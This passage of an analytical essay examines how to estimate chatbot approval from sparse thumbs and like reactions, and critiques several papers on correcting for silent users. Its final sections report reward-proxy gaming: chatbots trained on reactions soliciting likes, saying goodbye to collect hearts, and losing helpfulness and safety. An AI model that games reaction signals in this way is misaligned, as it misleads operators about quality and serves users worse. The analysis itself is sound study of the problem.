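κ = (d/u)·a/(1−a)

and solving for approval gives

a = κu/(κu + d)

In the example, κ = 1 gives a = 0.05/0.15 = 0.33, and κ = 6 gives a = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. So if disapprovers react between one and six times as often as approvers, between 33% and 75% of readers approve. This range is half as wide as the worst-case one. Reporting how the answer changes across a range of assumptions is called *sensitivity analysis*.

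The formula depends only on the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, so if both were a hundred times rarer, the same limits on κ would still give 33% to 75%. The worst-case range, though, would widen to 0.05% to 99.9%. At a chatbot's reaction rates, nearly all of the narrowing therefore comes from the assumed limits on κ. The raw score also affects the range. If 95% of thumbs are positive, the same limits put approval between 95% and 99%.

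With only a like button, there is no κ to bound, so the operator has to bound e₊ itself and divide the like rate by each bound.

Another option is to assume the same limits on everyone's propensity to react, whether or not they approve. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets each person's chance of entering a sample vary freely between two fixed values. Suppose every reader has between a 5% and a 30% chance of pressing a button. Then κ could be anything from one sixth to six, and we could conclude from the thumbs alone only that approval is between 8% and 75%.

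*An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tightens such ranges with facts about the whole population, such as the response rate. An operator who knows how many readers stayed silent can do the same. If at most 30% of approvers react, a thumbs-up rate of 5% means that at least 17% of readers approve. If the same limit holds for disapprovers, a thumbs-down rate of 10% means that at least 33% disapprove, so approval is between 17% and 67%.

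### Choosing the range

For a given log, each value of κ corresponds to exactly one approval rate. If an operator chooses a range of one to six for κ because the resulting approval rates, 33% to 75%, sound about right, they have assumed the answer. The evidence for κ has to come from somewhere else, and it is safer to fix the range before calculating the approval rates it implies.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) addresses the same question with a different limit, K, on the gap between the average of the recorded values and the average of the missing ones. It evaluates K by calculating in advance the probability that the gap will be at most K. This method suits samples that researchers draw by a known procedure, but people decide for themselves whether to press a thumbs button.

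In their simpler model of eBay, Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers left a rating after 82% of good transactions, 2% of mediocre ones and 41% of bad ones. Mediocre transactions far outnumbered bad ones, so buyers rated only about 4% of the two combined, which makes κ roughly 0.05. κ can't be that low in our thumbs example, because more than 100% of approvers would have to react. But it can evidently be well below 1, so a range from one sixth to six would be easier to defend than one to six. The wider range lowers the minimum estimated approval from 33% to 8%.

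Often the operator only wants to know whether most readers approve, which doesn't require a range. Approval exceeds 50% exactly when κ exceeds d/u, which is 2 in the example, so the operator can weigh the evidence on whether disapprovers react more than twice as often as approvers. Some analysts assign a probability to every value of κ, which produces a single estimate but requires another assumption.

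### Language models as readers of transcripts

A customer who gives no rating still leaves a transcript. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) have a language model read each transcript and answer a question such as whether the problem was solved. They use the answer as a *weak shadow variable* rather than as a substitute for the customer's rating. A weak shadow variable must satisfy the exclusion condition for ordinary shadow variables, but not completeness. The answer may be biased, crude or even pure noise, although pure noise wouldn't narrow the range.

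Suppose 1,000 customers could each rate a conversation as bad, middling or good, scored 1 to 3, and 170 of them do.

| Language model's reading | Rated bad | Rated middling | Rated good | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 4 | 12 | 90 | 484 |
| Problem not solved | 36 | 18 | 10 | 346 |

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the number of silent customers for each recorded one among those who found the conversation bad, middling and good. By the exclusion condition, these numbers are the same in both rows, so

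4w₁ + 12w₂ + 90w₃ = 484

36w₁ + 18w₂ + 10w₃ = 346

Completeness fails here because two equations can't determine three unknowns. But the equations still rule out most combinations, since none of the unknowns can be negative. Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest average rating that satisfy the equations by solving two *linear programs*, which are optimization problems with a linear goal and linear constraints. Here the average is between 2.23 and 2.36. Without the readings, it could be anywhere from 1.23 to 2.89. With real data, chance can make the equations contradict each other, so the method allows small violations but penalizes them.

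Approval can remain very uncertain even when the range for the average is narrow. At one end of the range in this example, 40 customers found the conversation bad, 556 middling and 404 good. At the other end, the numbers are 369, 30 and 601. The average is similar in both cases, but the share of customers with a bad experience could be 4% or 37%.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Since every dialogue had a rating, they had to simulate missing ratings. They paired each dialogue with a randomly chosen description of a person and asked a language model, playing that person, how likely it would be to leave a rating. They tried 12 prompts for reading the dialogues, three language models to read them, and three to simulate the customers.

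The ranges averaged 0.23 stars wide with the readings and 2.05 without them. The midpoints were off by 0.06 stars on average, an error about 41% smaller than that of classical methods. The readings didn't have to be very good, since their average correlations with the ratings ran from only 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the prompt. Yes-or-no questions about whether the issue was resolved gave the narrowest ranges, at 0.16 stars.

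A chatbot would be a much harder case. About half of the simulated customers left a rating, as the worst-case width of 2.05 on a four-star span implies. At the 0.6% rate among Google's developers, 3,300 dialogues would yield about 20 ratings, too few to fill in a table like the one above. The annotators also judged the same text that the language models were given, whereas a real customer's opinion may depend on things outside the transcript, such as whether the refund arrived.

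### Would annoyance give the game away?

When the only verdicts are thumbs-up and thumbs-down, any informative yes-or-no reading narrows the range to a single value, as the hidden code test did. This result depends entirely on the exclusion assumption.

Exclusion is doubtful if the reading detects annoyance. In one of the JD.com dialogues, a customer who can't find the service center asks the system, "Are you crazy?" Another customer with the same problem might be just as dissatisfied but leave without saying anything like that. *Angry customers don't come back, they get back*, a study of failed service encounters, found that anger and dissatisfaction are different emotions and affect customers' behavior differently. If angry customers are also more likely to press thumbs-down than equally dissatisfied calm ones, a reading that detects anger violates exclusion.

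Wrongly assuming exclusion can cause a large error. Suppose calm conversations have the same reaction rates as the code that runs, annoyed conversations have the same rates as the code that fails, and the two kinds of conversation are equally common. Exclusion again implies that 60% of users approve overall. But if disapprovers are 1.5 times as likely to react in annoyed conversations as in calm ones, the same four rates imply 50% approval, and if they are twice as likely, 38%.

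Chen and colleagues recommend asking the language model about facts, such as whether the task was completed, and keeping personal details out of the prompt. They recommend putting signs of temperament in the recorded features instead, so that exclusion only has to hold among customers who seem equally irritable. This is sensible, although a failed task can itself make people angry.

They also tested exclusion directly by checking whether, among dialogues with the same true rating, the reading still predicted the simulated customer's decision to leave a rating. The test rejected exclusion in about a quarter of the combinations of prompts and models, compared with about 5% expected by chance. When GPT-5.4-mini simulated the customers, the test rejected exclusion in nearly half of the combinations. The violations were fairly small, however. For every prompt, customers with different readings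 but the same true rating differed on average by less than 4.5 percentage points in their probability of leaving a rating.

I would expect real customers to do worse on this test.

An operator can't run the test on a real log, because it requires the silent customers' ratings. In the simulation, the researchers assigned personalities to dialogues at random, so the person deciding whether to leave a rating was never the person who had typed the messages. Real customers with short tempers do both, so the simulation also left out a likely source of trouble.

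For this reason, Chen and colleagues add a sensitivity analysis with a limit called ρ. At ρ = 0, exclusion holds exactly. At ρ = 0.2, the odds of staying silent under each reading may differ by at most about a fifth from the average for customers with the same opinion. The range widens as ρ grows. Like κ, ρ has to come from outside the log, and the gaps they measured among simulated customers are only a rough guide to it.

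### Which decisions can a range support?

A range of possible approval rates is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. If an operator would keep a chatbot that at least 30% of users approve of, a range of 33% to 75% is enough to decide to keep it. A threshold of 50% would leave the decision open, because the range includes rates on both sides of it.

Worst-case bounds can't show which of two chatbots has the higher approval rate if most users of each give no feedback, because both ranges of possible approval rates then include 50%, so they overlap. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes that wide bounds don't necessarily prevent comparisons between distributions. For yes-or-no verdicts, however, such a comparison requires far more responses than a chatbot gets.

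Limits on κ help much more. Suppose chatbot A gets 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, and chatbot B gets 6% of each. If κ is between one and six, approval is 33% to 75% for A and 50% to 86% for B. The ranges overlap, but if κ is the same for both chatbots, B has higher approval whatever that value is. B's ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is twice A's, so A can have higher approval only if its κ is more than twice B's. Assigning users to the chatbots at random would make the two groups of people alike, but κ could still differ if A's mistakes were more infuriating than B's.

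Manski describes two rules for choosing when either option could be better. Suppose approval is between 33% and 75% for the current chatbot and between 30% and 95% for a new one, and that any combination is possible. Under the *maximin* rule, the operator chooses the option with the better worst case, which is the current chatbot. Under the *minimax-regret* rule, the operator chooses the option with the smaller maximum shortfall compared with the other. Keeping the current chatbot could forgo up to 95 − 33 = 62 points of approval, while switching could forgo up to 75 − 30 = 45, so the operator would switch. If the operator can split the traffic, the minimax-regret choice is to send 62/(62 + 45) = 58% of users to the new chatbot. Neither rule shows which chatbot is better, and sensible people could prefer either rule.

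Ranking individual answers is even harder, because each answer may have its own κ. If we know only that κ lies between one and six, we can be certain that one answer has higher approval than another only when its ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is more than six times the other's.

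## Do current corrections of chatbot feedback recover approval?

Two papers from 2026 try to correct chatbot feedback for the people who stay silent. Morandi and Viswanathan estimate a chatbot's average approval rate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Wang and colleagues train a model on copies or likes to predict approval of each answer. Both methods get much closer to the truth than raw reactions do, but only on simulated reactions. A simulation lets researchers check their results against the truth, but they also have to decide how the simulated people react.

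### An average from thumbs

Morandi and Viswanathan sampled 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, in which GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as approval, which made the true approval rate 62.5%. Clustering software sorted about half of the sampled prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers discarded the rest, which resembled too few other prompts. An operator who did the same would learn nothing about approval in the discarded half of the traffic.

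They then simulated who presses a button. In each topic, approvers' propensity to react, e₊, was a random value between 2% and 12%, and disapprovers were κ times as likely to react, with κ between 1 and 10. Everyone who reacted gave their true opinion. About 17% of answers got a reaction, far more than the 0.6% among Google's developers. Only 26% of the reactions were thumbs-up.

Morandi and Viswanathan recognize that each topic gives two equations for three unknowns. Their models are Bayesian, so each starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes about the unknowns before seeing the log. Their preferred model has a weak prior on approval, which spreads probability over a wide range of values, and stronger priors on reacting, which put e₊ near 7% and κ near 2.5.

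| Assumption about reacting | Estimated approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw share of thumbs-up) | 26% | |
| Approvers and disapprovers react equally within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| One e₊, one e₋ and one approval rate for all topics, weak priors | 37% | 19–59% |
| Separate e₊ and e₋ for each topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| One e₊ and one e₋ for all topics, approval varies | 85% | 83–86% |
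| Separate e₊ and e₋ for each topic, stronger priors | 55% | 38–72% |

The four models with weak priors missed the true 62.5% by 22 to 33 points. The model that estimated 85% assumes constant propensities, as the earlier two-button examples did. Here the propensities varied between topics, so the model produced a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

### Is a prior on reacting also a prior on approval?

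Morandi and Viswanathan decided against putting an informative prior on approval because it would build in the answer. They argue that priors on e₊ and κ don't have this problem, because those priors describe how users respond to a pair of buttons and contain no information about whether the chatbot is good.

This is true before anyone looks at the log. But once u and d are known, a prior on κ implies a prior on approval, because a = κu/(κu + d). A prior on e₊ does too, because a = u/e₊.

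In the simulation, u was about 4.4% and d about 12.3%, so we can compare what the center of each prior implies with how the simulated users behaved.

| | Center of the prior | Simulated users overall | Approval implied by the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers' propensity e₊ | 7% | 7% | 62% |
| Ratio κ | 2.5 | 4.7 | 47% |

The model's estimate of 55% falls between the two implied rates. This calculation explains the estimate only roughly, because it combines all the topics while the model fits each one separately. It does show that the information came from the priors. The prior on e₊ was centered on the right value, but the prior on κ was too low, which pulled the estimate below the true value.

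The match for e₊ is expected, because Morandi and Viswanathan report that they calibrated the prior on a sample of the simulator's history. The simulator drew each topic's e₊ evenly from 2% to 12%, which averages 7%. The prior on κ matches less well but is still fairly close to the simulator, where κ was about 3.2 in a typical topic.

### Varying one prior's accuracy and not the other's

Morandi and Viswanathan changed only the highest possible κ to check whether the method depends on how strongly dissatisfaction drives reactions.

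| Highest possible κ | Error of the raw share (points) | Error of the preferred model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

They describe this as robustness across a wide range of bias, but e₊ had the same distribution in every row, so one of the two priors was always right. In each of the last three rows, the thumbs-up rate works out to about 4.4%. Dividing it by 7% gives an approval rate of 62%, within a point of the truth, without using the thumbs-down data. An analyst who trusted the prior on e₊ completely would have estimated approval more accurately than the model in each of those rows.

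The experiment never varied e₊ as a whole. If the same users had reacted half as often, with approval unchanged, both u and d would have halved. The center of the prior on κ would still have implied 47% approval, but the center of the prior on e₊ would have implied only 31%. Both estimates would have been well below the true 62.5%.

In the first row, approvers and disapprovers within each topic reacted at equal rates, so there was nothing to correct within a topic. The raw share of thumbs-up was off by only 2.5 points, and the simplest model, which assumes equal propensities within each topic, was off by 0.8 points. The preferred model was off by 12.5 points. Its prior treats κ = 2.5 as the most plausible value, which would imply an approval rate of around 80%, so the error was presumably upward. The log data couldn't have corrected this error because they fit κ = 2.5 and κ = 1 equally well.

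Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the main simulation with 50 random sets of propensities. The preferred model's 95% interval contained the true value in every run, while the simplest model's interval never did. However, the preferred model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and its estimate was too low in 45 runs. All 50 runs had the same true approval rate and drew propensities from the same distributions, so they don't show how often the interval would contain the true value for a chatbot whose users react differently.

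The models' fit to the log gave almost no guidance. The models that estimated 36% and 55% predicted the data about equally well, and the difference in fit was smaller than its standard error. Morandi and Viswanathan rightly warn against choosing a correction by its fit and recommend judging it on data where the truth is known.

### Setting the priors from a dashboard

A real operator has no simulator settings to look up, so Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the rates on the product's dashboard, assuming for this step only that half of the users approve. The prior for e₊ is then centered on twice the thumbs-up rate, and the prior for κ on the thumbs-down rate divided by the thumbs-up rate. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, the centers are 10% for e₊ and 2 for κ. They write that this needs no estimate of quality.

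The recipe centers its priors on 50% approval whatever the data, because it assumes 50% to begin with. Dividing u by 2u always gives one half, and so does substituting κ = d/u into the formula for approval. A chatbot with 9% thumbs-up and 1% thumbs-down would get priors centered on 50% approval, and so would one with the rates reversed. In the main simulation, the recipe would also have centered both priors on 50%, although true approval was 62.5%.

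The paper defends the shortcut on the grounds that the priors are wide and that any approval rate from 30% to 70% would give them broadly similar centers. It describes this range as wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the range is an assumption about quality, and the paper's opening example includes a figure outside it. In that deployment, thumbs suggested 34% approval and the "recovered" figure was 83%. The word "recovered" suggests that 83% was the output of a correction. The paper cites an earlier disclosure, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *BIAS-CORRECTED MULTI-AGENT USER FEEDBACK ANALYSIS SYSTEM FOR LLM PERFORMANCE OPTIMIZATION*, whose abstract describes the system but no independent measurement of quality.

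If the whole gap between 34% and 83% came from disapprovers reacting more often, κ would have to be about 9.5. At κ = 2.5, the same thumbs imply 56% approval. Some of the gap may have come from differences between topics instead, but the deployment would have been an unusual case under the default prior.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. That ratio is d/u, which can be counted directly, and it equals κ only if exactly half of the users approve.

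The recipe is more useful for tracking changes, since the operator sets the priors once and keeps them fixed. Suppose 80% of users approve, with e₊ at 6.25% and e₋ at 50%, which gives the thumbs rates in the example. The first estimate will be near 50%. If approval then rises to 90%, thumbs-up rise to 5.6% and thumbs-down fall to 5%, and the two centers now imply approval of 56% and 69%. The estimate is still far too low, but it moves in the right direction as long as the update didn't change how readily people react.

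### Four hidden groups of readers

Wang and colleagues work with a one-sided channel and want an approval rate for every answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, produces a *reward model*, which scores answers so that a developer can train a chatbot to earn high scores. They assume that a user copies an answer if and only if the user approves of it and is "active," meaning ready to act on approval. This gives four groups. If 60% of readers approve and 20% are active, regardless of whether they approve, the groups have these sizes:

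| Group | Copies? | Share of all readers | Share of silent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, active | Yes | 12% | |
| Approves, passive | No | 48% | 55% |
| Disapproves, active | No | 8% | 9% |
| Disapproves, passive | No | 32% | 36% |

A large language model with fixed weights, called the *backbone*, first turns each question and answer into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks take these numbers as input. One estimates approval and the other estimates the probability of being active. Training repeats the following steps:

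1. Use the two networks' current estimates to calculate the probability that each silent reader belongs to each of the three silent groups.
2. Adjust the approval network, counting each copy as one approval and this silent reader as 0.55 of an approval.
3. Adjust the other network, counting each copy as one active reader and this silent reader as 0.09 of one.

Bekker and Davis's SAR-EM alternates in much the same way, but it lets the propensity depend only on a few features the analyst names. Both of ImplicitRM's networks use everything in the text, so ImplicitRM has no exclusion restriction to separate approval from the propensity to copy.

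### What does the proof of unbiasedness assume?

Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss they would calculate if they knew every reader's verdict. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones.

Anyone who could meet that condition would already know the approval rate. In the example, 12% of readers copy, and 55% of the other 88% approve silently, so the approval rate that the network is supposed to learn is 12% + 0.55 × 88% ≈ 60%. The theorem therefore shows that an operator who knows how many silent readers approve can train an unbiased reward model, but it doesn't show that ImplicitRM will estimate that number correctly.

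Repeating the steps doesn't lead to the right probabilities either. Suppose 120 of 1,000 readers copy. If the networks start at the true values, 60% approval and 20% active, step 1 assigns 480 silent readers to the approvers. With the 120 who copied, that makes 600, so the approval estimate stays at 60%. If the networks start at 20% approval and 60% active instead, step 1 assigns 80 silent readers to the approvers, which makes 200 in total, and the approval estimate stays at 20%. Any other pair of values whose product is 12% also stays unchanged.

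The likelihood of the log depends only on the product of the two estimates, so swapping the networks leaves it unchanged, as with the two logistic curves. ImplicitRM adds nothing that distinguishes the two networks. They have the same input and the same number and size of layers, and steps 2 and 3 are symmetric. If both networks started with identical weights, they would stay identical throughout training, and a good fit would require each to output the square root of the copy rate.

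These errors are serious in the case that motivates the method, where people copy factual answers more readily than conversation. In the earlier example with likes, 40% of readers approved of the factual answers and 80% approved of the chat, but the reaction rates were 8% and 2%. The swapped solution gives approval rates of 20% and 2.5%, and the square roots are 28% and 14%. Both rank the factual answers first, as the raw counts do, although readers prefer the chat.

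### Why did the method do well in the experiments?

In experiments, ImplicitRM clearly beat a naive method that counts every silent reader as disapproving. Wang and colleagues used known ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split the ratings into two classes at the median, hid some of the approvals, and scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for always predicting their average.

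| Dataset | Naive method | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Something other than the likelihood must have pushed the approval network in the right direction. It may have been the way the researchers simulated copying. The chance that an answer was copied depended only on whether its label was positive. According to the appendix, they then hid or revealed approvals at random to reach a chosen copying rate among approvers. Every approver therefore seems to have had the same propensity to copy, which older methods already handle. The simulation has no equivalent of people copying factual answers but not conversations.

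Each answer also had a single label, so in effect either every reader approved of it or none did. Methods that assume a constant propensity to react need some answers that every reader approves of in order to fix the level, and these labels supply them. But real readers often disagree about the same chatbot answer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether modeling the propensity matters by freezing the network that estimates it. R² fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.31 to 0.22 on HelpSteer. They conclude that propensities differ between answers. But if approvers' propensity was constant in the simulation, R² more likely fell because the frozen network's propensity estimates were at the wrong level.

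A model can also get a higher R² without separating approval from the propensity to react. Suppose everyone approves of half the answers, nobody approves of the other half, and a quarter of approvers copy. A naive model with unlimited data predicts 25% for the good answers and 0% for the bad ones, which gives an R² of −0.13. Two identical networks whose outputs multiply to the copy rate would each predict √0.25 = 50% for the good answers, raising R² to 0.50. Both models rank the answers perfectly, and neither has learned that everyone approves of the good ones. The real networks presumably started from different random weights, so this may not be what happened, but the example shows that R² can rise just because the predictions are higher.

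The backbone is another possible source of information, because the default, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, was already a trained reward model. RLHFlow, a collection of training code, lists it among the models trained with that code. The accompanying report, *RLHF Workflow* (2024), includes HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF in its training data for reward models. The backbone had therefore probably learned from people's or GPT-4's judgments of some of the same material, and its numbers may have made approval unusually easy to detect.

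This can't explain all of the improvement, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Wang and colleagues also tried five general language models as backbones, and ImplicitRM beat the naive method with every one. With Qwen3-8B, R² rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The simulated copying was the same in these runs, so constant propensity is the more likely explanation.

Finally, they used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small chatbots, and had another language model judge whether the chatbots' replies to harmful requests were safe. On one benchmark, the share of safe replies from the larger chatbot was 84% with the naive reward model, 91% with the best rival and 93% with ImplicitRM. The learned scores were good enough to be useful, but the experiment tested the recovery of hidden safety labels and involved no actual decisions about whether to copy a reply.

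### Work with real feedback

Researchers have begun to use feedback from actual users, but mostly to predict it rather than to correct for the users who give none. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 70,000 logs from a Chinese AI assistant in *UXBench*. A sample of 40,000 sessions contained only 65 presses of the dislike button. They supplemented these with signs of dissatisfaction in the conversations, such as repeated questions (10,337) and follow-up messages sent too quickly for the user to have read the answer. They also note that people may share an answer because they like it or to complain about it, which undermines the assumption that only people who approve react.

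The benchmark treats these signals as the truth about users' experience. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad responses, the most accurate of 26 general-purpose models recognized 89% of the good ones but only 62% of the bad ones. A model the researchers trained on user feedback recognized 82% and 72%, respectively. These scores measure how well a model predicts the signals users leave. They don't show what users who left no signals thought, and the equal split means the test can't provide an average approval rate.

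*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues) trains a reward model on 186,000 pieces of feedback extracted from real chatbot conversations. This avoids simulated reactions, but the model learns nothing from a user who reads a good answer and leaves. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues), a related paper by some of the ImplicitRM researchers, also aims to learn from users' ordinary behavior instead of from hired annotators.

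Live product experiments have the same gap. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a study of a tool that designs app screens, randomly assigned users to two versions and counted voluntary thumbs ratings per 1,000 screens. Even with random assignment, a rise in thumbs-up could come from higher approval or a higher propensity to react.

### What would a real test need?

A convincing test needs both real reactions and verdicts from the same users, including those who stayed silent. Chang and colleagues come close with their mouse and gaze recordings, but their workers couldn't choose to stay silent.

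An operator could let people use a chatbot as usual, give them a chance to react, and then ask a random sample what they thought of the responses. The operator would have to pay enough for nearly everyone to reply. A language model's opinion would be a poor substitute, because the models in Hong and colleagues' test failed to recognize many bad responses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

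The researchers would have to fix the priors, the network settings and the rule for ending training before they saw any verdicts. Wang and colleagues stopped training early when progress stalled, but they don't specify how they measured progress. If they used true labels, those labels could have helped select the right solution, and an operator wouldn't have them.

The test should also include answers that people react to at different rates for reasons unrelated to approval, such as code and sympathetic replies. Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out if researchers compared only the overall averages. An easier first step for ImplicitRM would be to repeat the simulations with propensities that fall as approval rises, and with several sets of random starting weights. If the two networks swapped roles between runs, that would be direct evidence that the log doesn't determine which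 is which. If they didn't, the starting weights or the networks' design might still be favoring one solution.

If 400 randomly chosen users all gave verdicts, the operator could estimate the average approval rate with a 95% interval about 10 points wide, compared with the 40 points typical of Morandi and Viswanathan's model. The correction would then be useful only if its priors stayed accurate afterwards, without another poll. Morandi and Viswanathan expect the priors to carry over to new versions of a chatbot, and even to other products, as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends deliberate interventions to make up for the limits of passively collected data. The operator could test Morandi and Viswanathan's claim with a simple intervention, by polling a random sample of users before and after replacing the model behind the chatbot and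 checking whether e₊ and κ had changed.

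## What happens when a model is trained to earn reactions?

Morandi and Viswanathan claim that propensities to react carry over to a new model. This is least plausible when the operator has trained the new model to earn reactions, because that training can change the propensity to react as well as approval.

### Two ways to get more likes

Since u = a·e₊, a new model changes the like rate by

new u / old u = (new a / old a) · (new e₊ / old e₊)

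Suppose 60% of readers approve of a chatbot's answers and 5% of those press like, which gives a like rate of 3%. After training, the rate is 4.5%. Approval may have risen to 90%, with 5% of approvers still pressing like. Or approval may still be 60%, with 7.5% of approvers now pressing like because the chatbot ends its answers with "If this helped, please tap like!" Training on likes rewards both changes equally.

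The propensity to react also has far more room to grow than approval. Approval of 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.67, while a propensity of 5% can rise by a factor of up to 20. If only 0.2% of approvers react, the propensity can rise by a factor of up to 500. A chatbot that most people already like therefore can't double its like rate through approval alone, though this doesn't prove that the propensity is easier to raise.

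A correction that was accurate before training can fail afterwards. Suppose the operator had polled the old model's readers and found that e₊ was 5%. Dividing the new like rate by 5% would give 90% approval, which could be exactly right or 30 points too high. Estimating a propensity for each answer, as ImplicitRM attempts, doesn't avoid the problem. The old log contains few answers that ask for a like, so it provides little information about how people respond to them.

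Training can also make a rare error common. In one widely used method, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring one. Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to each prompt, 1% of all answers ask for a like, and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of the four asks for a like is 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%, so one round of selection nearly quadruples the share of such answers. The reward model's error therefore matters more with each round, even though it hardly affected tests on the old log.

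### Meta's love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot on reactions and tested it on live users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the data, and counted every other message as a negative example. The reward model therefore learned to predict reactions, u, with no attempt to separate approval from them.

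Given one message with a heart and one without, the scoring model rated the first higher about 85% of the time. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot also answered the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions, varying only the weight of the love score and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

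| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The 95% intervals are wide, at about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37% respectively.

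Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness for the aggressive version, but a percentage means little for a score with an arbitrary zero point. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Under the formula normally used for such models, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time.

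The aggressive version also said goodbye too often, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, it repeated its farewell each time the user typed gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

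The word "bye" directly accounts for little of the gain. If the extra farewells also earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised love reactions by about 2%, compared with the total gain of 28%. But ending conversations early could have had a larger effect, because Meta counted hearts per message. If one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart, shortening the average conversation from ten chatbot messages to eight raises the love rate from 0.1% to 0.125%, even though no more people give a heart.

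The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. It also sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because users rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

### Did more people approve?

Hearts form a one-sided channel, so the live test can't answer this. If half of the users approved of the baseline's messages, at least three accounts of the aggressive version fit the data:

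| | Approval a | Approvers' propensity e₊ | Love rate u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.20% | 0.100% |
| Aggressive, more approval | 64% | 0.20% | 0.128% |
| Aggressive, more reacting | 50% | 0.256% | 0.128% |
| Aggressive, less approval | 40% | 0.32% | 0.128% |

If more than 78% of users approved of the baseline, higher approval can't explain the whole gain, because approval would have to exceed 100%.

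The correlation of 0.95 doesn't favor any of these three accounts, since they all predict the same number of love reactions. The drop in helpfulness is only weak evidence that approval didn't rise by much, because annotators may want different things from users, which was the reason for training on users' reactions.

Han and colleagues studied retention by comparing new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14. After controlling for the number of prompts and the use of image generation, they found that a love rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. A thumbs-up rate 10 points higher was associated with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down rate 10 points higher with 7% lower odds.

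This suggests that hearts carry some information about satisfaction. But the comparison is between users, and the friendly, talkative people who give hearts may be more likely to return regardless of what the chatbot writes. The data also come from before the training, when the chatbot had not yet learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye. Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny. Assuming the love rate in this analysis is also hearts per message, a 28% gain is 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

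The paper calls love reactions "practical proxies" and says it doesn't claim to optimize users' true satisfaction. The live test can't support a stronger claim. It used the same reaction as both the training goal and the measure of success, so it could show only that the training achieved its goal.

### Live feedback in 2026

Another group at Meta decided against training directly on predicted reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group trained models to predict several signals, including thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation. These two predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but the group found biases that a chatbot could exploit.

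Most of these biases are differences in the propensity to react. Users often didn't react to a helpful clarifying question but pressed thumbs-up on the final answer, so the thumbs model favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the activity alone. The team eventually used the predictions only as additional scores when choosing answers for the training data.

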